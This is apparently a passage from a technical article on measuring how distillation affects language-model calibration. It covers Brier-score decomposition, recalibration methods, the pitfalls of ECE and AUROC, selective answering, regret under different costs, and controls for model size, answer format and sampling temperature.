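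For example, a teacher might be right 90% of the time on one kind of question and 50% of the time on another, equally common kind. Two students could give the same answers as the teacher but differ in the confidence they state.

| Model | Stated confidence | Miscalibration | Resolution | Base-rate uncertainty | Brier score | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 90% and 50% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
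| Uniform student | 70% and 70% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Overconfident student | 100% and 80% | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

For the overconfident student, the errors are 10 and 30 points, so its miscalibration is $(0.1^2+0.3^2)/2 = 0.05$. Its raw score is the worst of the three, but it becomes as good as the teacher if an operator reads its "100%" as 90% and its "80%" as 50%. The uniform student has a better raw score, but reinterpreting its probabilities in this way can't improve it.

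The base-rate term depends only on accuracy. It is 0.21 for a model that is right 70% of the time and 0.09 for one that is right 90% of the time, so a less accurate student can have a worse Brier score even if it is equally well calibrated. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) describes a common adjustment called the skill score, the proportional improvement in Brier score over always stating the base rate. In the example, it is 0.19 for the teacher, zero for the uniform student and −0.05 for the overconfident one. The skill score still mixes miscalibration with resolution, so it doesn't replace splitting the Brier score into its terms.

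The split is exact only if all answers in a group have the same confidence. Grouping answers by ranges such as 80–90% leaves a small remainder.

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026) give a version that measures lost information directly in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*. It compares the probability of success given only the model's confidence with the best probability given all the information about the case. For the uniform student, the loss is $\bigl((0.7-0.9)^2+(0.7-0.5)^2\bigr)/2 = 0.04$, which equals the missing resolution. For real questions, the best probability is unknown, so they suggest estimating it with a stronger model. The searching teacher is an obvious candidate, but its output would first have to be fitted to the student's successes instead of its own.

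### Recalibrating before comparing

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado prove that correcting a model's confidence after training can remove miscalibration but can't recover lost information. If the correction never reverses the order of two confidence levels, it can create ties but otherwise leaves the ranking of answers unchanged. So if a student matches the teacher's Brier score after recalibration, distillation distorted only its confidence scale. If the student still scores worse with the same accuracy, it has probably lost resolution.

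The correction must be flexible enough, though, because a developer who tries only temperature scaling might mistake the error it leaves for lost resolution. Temperature scaling can move 80% closer to 50%, but it reaches 50% only by moving every other confidence there too. Platt scaling rescales the log-odds of a confidence and adds a shift. If the overconfident student's confidences were 99% and 80%, dividing the log-odds by 1.46 and subtracting 0.95 would give almost exactly 90% and 50%. Neither method can change a confidence of 100%, because its log-odds are infinite. Isotonic regression, which fits the best non-decreasing step function, can, but it usually needs more data.

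The diagnosis can reverse a ranking, as Alves and Vermeersch (2026) found in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*. They compared three ways of estimating confidence in 10,705 answers from a language model with 2 billion parameters: a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, a separate model called Laya that judges the answer in one pass, and the language model's own stated confidence. Nearly all the questions were about a given passage of text, and about 81% of the answers were right.

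| Source of confidence | ECE before | Resolution | Brier score before | Brier score after | Answers accepted at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on internal activity | 22 points | 0.064 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 62.1% |
| Laya | 7 points | 0.029 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.2% |
| Model's own statement | 7 points | 0.012 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0% |

Before correction, the classifier had by far the highest ECE and the worst Brier score of the three signals. After Platt scaling, its ECE fell to 0.6 points and its Brier score was the lowest of any method tested. A developer who chose by uncorrected ECE would have rejected the only one of the three that can safely automate most of the work. The comparison somewhat favors the classifier, because only the classifier was trained on marked answers to the same kinds of question.

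Alves and Vermeersch attribute the classifier's underconfidence partly to how answers were marked. Each training question had one accepted answer, but each test question had several, so more test answers counted as right. A teacher and student could likewise appear to differ in calibration if their answers were marked by different rules.

### What calibration error hides

The ECE depends on how the tester groups the answers. Lin and colleagues note that changing the number of groups, or giving each group the same number of answers instead of an equally wide confidence range, can change which method ranks first. Small samples also inflate the ECE. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 answers, ten in each of ten confidence ranges, chance alone will produce an ECE of about 10 points. With 10,000 answers, it falls to about 1 point. A teacher tested on 200 questions because its search is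 slow would therefore look worse than an equally calibrated student tested on 20,000.

ECE also depends on accuracy. A model that always states 100% confidence has an ECE of 2 points if it is right 98% of the time and 40 points if it is right 60% of the time, though its confidence is equally uninformative in both cases. This is how distillation could lower ECE while raising stated confidence in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues.

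Errors can cancel across tasks as well. GLiDE's ECE is 2.0 points overall, but it ranges from 1.8 points on language tasks to 7.5 on knowledge questions. ECE also doesn't measure how often a model is confidently wrong. FlexDM, another model in the same comparison, had an ECE of 4.4 points, but only 0.25% of its answers were wrong with at least 95% confidence, compared with 0.72% for GLiDE. Making fewer confident errors didn't make FlexDM the better model, because its Brier score was much worse.

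A tester should therefore report the overconfidence gap and the Brier split alongside the ECE.

### Ranking and selective answering

The AUROC measures only ranking and needs no grouping. In the worked example, it is the same for the teacher and the overconfident student, and 0.5 for the uniform student.

But the AUROC averages over all thresholds, while an operator uses one. Alves and Vermeersch also trained three classifiers that used only the text of the question, passage and answer. All three had an AUROC of 0.80, but when the accepted answers had to be 95% accurate, one could accept 22.7% of all answers, another 17.8% and the third only 9.0%. The share a classifier can accept under a strict target depends on whether any wrong answers are among its highest scores, which has little effect on the AUROC.

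A selective-prediction curve plots the accuracy of the accepted answers against the share accepted. GLiDE is right 81.5% of the time if it answers everything. Accepting only answers with at least 50% confidence keeps 90.8% of them and raises accuracy to 86.2%. With a threshold of 80%, it keeps 67.9% and accuracy is 95.0%. Plotting the teacher, student and control together shows how many more cases a person would have to review after distillation to keep the same error rate.

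The operator should choose the threshold on one set of answers and test it on another. One of the text-only classifiers had a threshold chosen for 97% accuracy but reached only 94.2% on new answers, so its error rate was nearly twice what was intended. The student also needs enough distinct confidence levels. The model's stated confidence took only eight values across the 10,705 answers, which left the operator few thresholds to choose from.

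A high AUROC can also be an artifact of output length, which Lin and colleagues warn may affect both confidence and correctness. For example, a teacher that reasons longest about the hardest problems could get a good AUROC from its word count alone. Comparing each model with a baseline that predicts correctness from length alone would show whether this is happening.

### Questions on which search changed the answer

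Overall calibration measures can hide miscalibration on the questions where search matters most. Suppose search confirms the teacher's first answer on 80% of questions and overturns it on the rest. A student is right on 90% of the first group and 40% of the second, and it always states 80% confidence. Its overall accuracy is also 80%, so its ECE is zero. But it is underconfident by 10 points on the first group and overconfident by 40 points on the second.

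To run this test, the developer measures how much the search changed the teacher's probabilities. A convenient measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes. If the search moves a 70–30 split to 20–80, the distance is 0.5. The developer groups the questions by this distance, separates those on which the leading answer changed, and computes each model's overconfidence gap in each group. When testing the teacher's calibration, the developer should take its confidence from a second, independent search, because random variation in a single search would affect both the grouping and the result.

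A gap in these groups doesn't show that the training was faulty, because the groups use information the student never had. The control is the fairer standard. If it has the same 40-point gap on overturned answers, a model of that size may be unable to recognize those questions in one pass, and the developer should send doubtful questions to the search.

In a related test, *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* sorted 1,000 trivia questions by how far two estimates of the teacher's confidence disagreed, one from a probe of its internal activity and one from how often its samples gave the same answer. On the 20% of questions where the estimates disagreed most, a student trained on the sample frequencies differed from those frequencies by 41.5 points on average, but from the probe's estimates, which it hadn't trained on, by only 12.6 points. The paper concludes that sample frequency is too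 noisy on these questions for a student to learn. An average over all the questions would not have shown where the student failed to match its training data.

For agents, it also helps to group results by the number of steps taken. Lin and colleagues tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that pooling the steps hid overconfidence that appeared only late. The agents' stated confidence also didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Because all steps in a run share one outcome, a developer should resample whole runs, not single steps, when estimating the uncertainty of the result.

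### Tests with known answers

Ordinary questions only let a tester check whether an answer was right, but computer-generated problems can also show what confidence would have been correct.

Simulation-based calibration, which Sean Talts and colleagues described in 2018, does this for networks that infer hidden quantities. The tester draws a true value from the prior, simulates data from it, asks the network for, say, nine random draws from its posterior, and ranks the true value among them. If the network's posterior is correct, each of the ten possible ranks comes up equally often over many repetitions, so the true value lies outside all nine draws 20% of the time. If the network's bell curve has the correct center but half the correct width, this happens about 48% of the time. Too many ranks at both ends indicate overconfidence, too many in the middle indicate excess caution, and a tilt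 toward one end indicates bias. Like the coverage tests described earlier, this test doesn't measure resolution.

*Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (Porcedda, 2026) applies a similar idea to models that choose from a list, such as Jev. Its dataset, Sys1Cal-v1, has 92 problems in which the probability of a statement follows exactly from the information given. Some problems state the probability or give counts, such as 800 objects of one kind and 200 of another. Others require Bayes' rule or several updates in a row. Rewriting the problems as prose, tables or ratios produces 365 items. The tester can see the error on each item, whereas detecting a 15-point error from right and wrong answers would take dozens of similar questions.

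Jev's results depended heavily on the answer format.

| Answer format | Mean error | Mean change when reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the statement is true | 8.2 points | 4.4 points |
| Ten-step scale from false to true | 11.4 points | 6.6 points |
| Choice between "true" and "false" | 23.6 points | 10.0 points |

In the third format, Jev gave far too high a probability to "true" whenever the correct figure was above 50%. Porcedda suggests that Jev sets some probability aside for "uncertain", and that the forced choice discards it and rescales the rest. Reversing this supposed distortion roughly halved the mean error, from 23.6 to 12.0 points. The paper's most striking figure, a median score of 0.978, comes from replacing each probability with a range, on average 29 points wide, and measuring the error only outside that range, so it isn't comparable with these results. The comparable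 median rose from 0.771 to 0.903. Porcedda acknowledges that the results don't establish that Jev has a hidden third answer.

These problems test whether a model can work out a probability from the information given. A student might do that well and still estimate poorly how often its own answers are wrong. Multi-step problems are the most relevant to distillation because a search can work through the steps and a single pass may not.

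Another kind of test can be done without knowing the correct answers. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested Jev on 160 texts, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applies. They asked whether each label applied, whether it did not, and which of the three was right. For each label, the probabilities that it applies and that it does not must add up to 100%.

Jev's answers missed that total by 6.4 points on average, of which random variation between identical requests would explain only about 1.3 points. When Jev judged the three labels separately, its probabilities added up to 114% on average. The labels must average 33.3% and Jev gave them 38.0%, so we can detect this calibration error without marking any answers. The inconsistency was 14.2 points when Jev was unsure, with a probability between 30% and 70% for a label, but 1.8 points when the probability was at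 most 10% or at least 90%.

Probabilities near 0 or 100% leave little room for inconsistency, so a student could seem more coherent than its teacher merely because distillation made it overconfident. Li and colleagues guarded against this when comparing Jev with Qwen3.8-27B by looking only at questions on which the two gave similar probabilities. On those questions, Jev's error was 2.8 points and Qwen's was 25.7. Consistency also doesn't measure resolution, since a model that assigns every label a probability of one third passes all of these checks.

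### Whether choices follow confidence

A student may have sound probabilities but ignore them when it acts, so a full test also has to vary the stakes. Suppose a wrong answer incurs a loss of 100 and handing the question to a person incurs a loss of $D$. The best policy is to hand the question over whenever the chance of error exceeds $D/100$. Regret is the extra expected loss from a model's choices compared with the best policy. The next table gives the regret of the two students from the worked example if each acts on its stated confidence.

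| Cost of handing over | Lowest expected cost | Regret: uniform student | Regret: overconfident student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 15 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 25 | 17.5 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| 40 | 25 | 5 | 5 |
| 60 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

When the penalty for handing over a question is 25, the overconfident student answers everything, because it estimates its chance of error at no more than 20%. The uniform student hands everything over, including the questions it would get right 90% of the time. Neither student is worse at every penalty, so a test at a single penalty could favor either. Recalibration would remove all of the overconfident student's regret but wouldn't reduce the uniform student's.

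Porcedda gives an example in which miscalibration changes the action. A wrong decision carries a loss of 100, and deferring carries a loss of 45. Jev's raw probability of 63.2% favors treating a statement as true. If the corrected probability of 40% is right, that choice has an expected loss of 60, compared with 40 for treating the statement as false, so the regret is 20.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the penalty for wrong answers on three sets of questions, from school mathematics to expert-level problems. The models' stated confidence didn't fall, and their ECE and Brier scores stayed about the same. Stable confidence is reasonable because a larger penalty doesn't make an answer less likely to be right. But a model should decline to answer more often as the penalty rises, so the tester has to record whether it answers as well as its confidence.

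The penalty for gathering information can vary too. In the tiger problem described earlier, when listening loses 1 point, the best rule is to wait until one door leads the other by three growls. The best lead is four if the penalty is 0.1 points and two if it is 2 points. A student that always waits for a lead of three has learned a fixed habit, but it scores only about 0.4 points below the best rule at either of those other penalties. At the 1-point penalty, a student that opens a door after the first growl scores almost 13 points below the best rule. Measuring regret shows how harmful each failure is, which counting how often a student listens would not do.

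Measuring regret for a real system requires the outcome of both options, so the tester has to run each case twice, once with the student acting immediately and once with the extra information or help. Risk alone can't replace this comparison. Lin and colleagues point out that two cases can be equally likely to fail when a quick question would prevent failure in one and nothing could prevent it in the other.

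### Controls

Student size can account for a large change in calibration. Allahyar and colleagues trained smaller GLiDE models to match the probabilities of the 27-billion-parameter version. The ECE was 2.1 points for the 27B model, 1.7 for the 9B model, 6.6 for the 2B model and 7.6 for the 0.8B model. A developer who saw only the 2B result would need a control of the same size to tell whether the labels or the smaller network caused the increase.

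The answer format has to be the same for all three models. A model's probabilities for a statement and its negation should add up to 100%. Li and colleagues found that Qwen's total was 26 points too low on average when they used the probability of its first word, and 5 points too high when Qwen wrote the probabilities out. If a tester measured the teacher's confidence one way and the student's the other, the difference could look like an effect of distillation.

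Sampling temperature creates a similar problem. In an earlier example, a temperature of 0.5 raised a 60% share to 78%. A student trained on a teacher's answers sampled at that temperature would learn the 78% share. If it were then compared with the same teacher run at a temperature of 1, distillation would appear to have made it overconfident, even though it matched its training data exactly.

The mix of cases should also match, or the tester should report each kind separately. When Alves and Vermeersch applied their classifier to six unfamiliar datasets, the language model's accuracy fell from 81% to 65%. The classifier still ranked answers fairly well, with its AUROC falling from 0.88 to 0.83. But the share of answers it could accept at 95% accuracy fell from 62.1% to 20.7%, even with a newly chosen threshold. They could not tell how much of the drop came from the harder questions and how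 much from the classifier.

Finally, the tester must not let a model choose which of its answers count. Suppose the student in the worked example declines half of the questions it would get right only 50% of the time. Its accuracy on the rest is 77%, against 70% for a teacher that answers everything, although the student has no knowledge the teacher lacks. For agents, Lin and colleagues recommend switching off any rule that stops a run when confidence is low, because the rule also affects which moments are tested. If the deployed system will use such a rule, or will pick the best of several answers, the developer should test the complete system separately.
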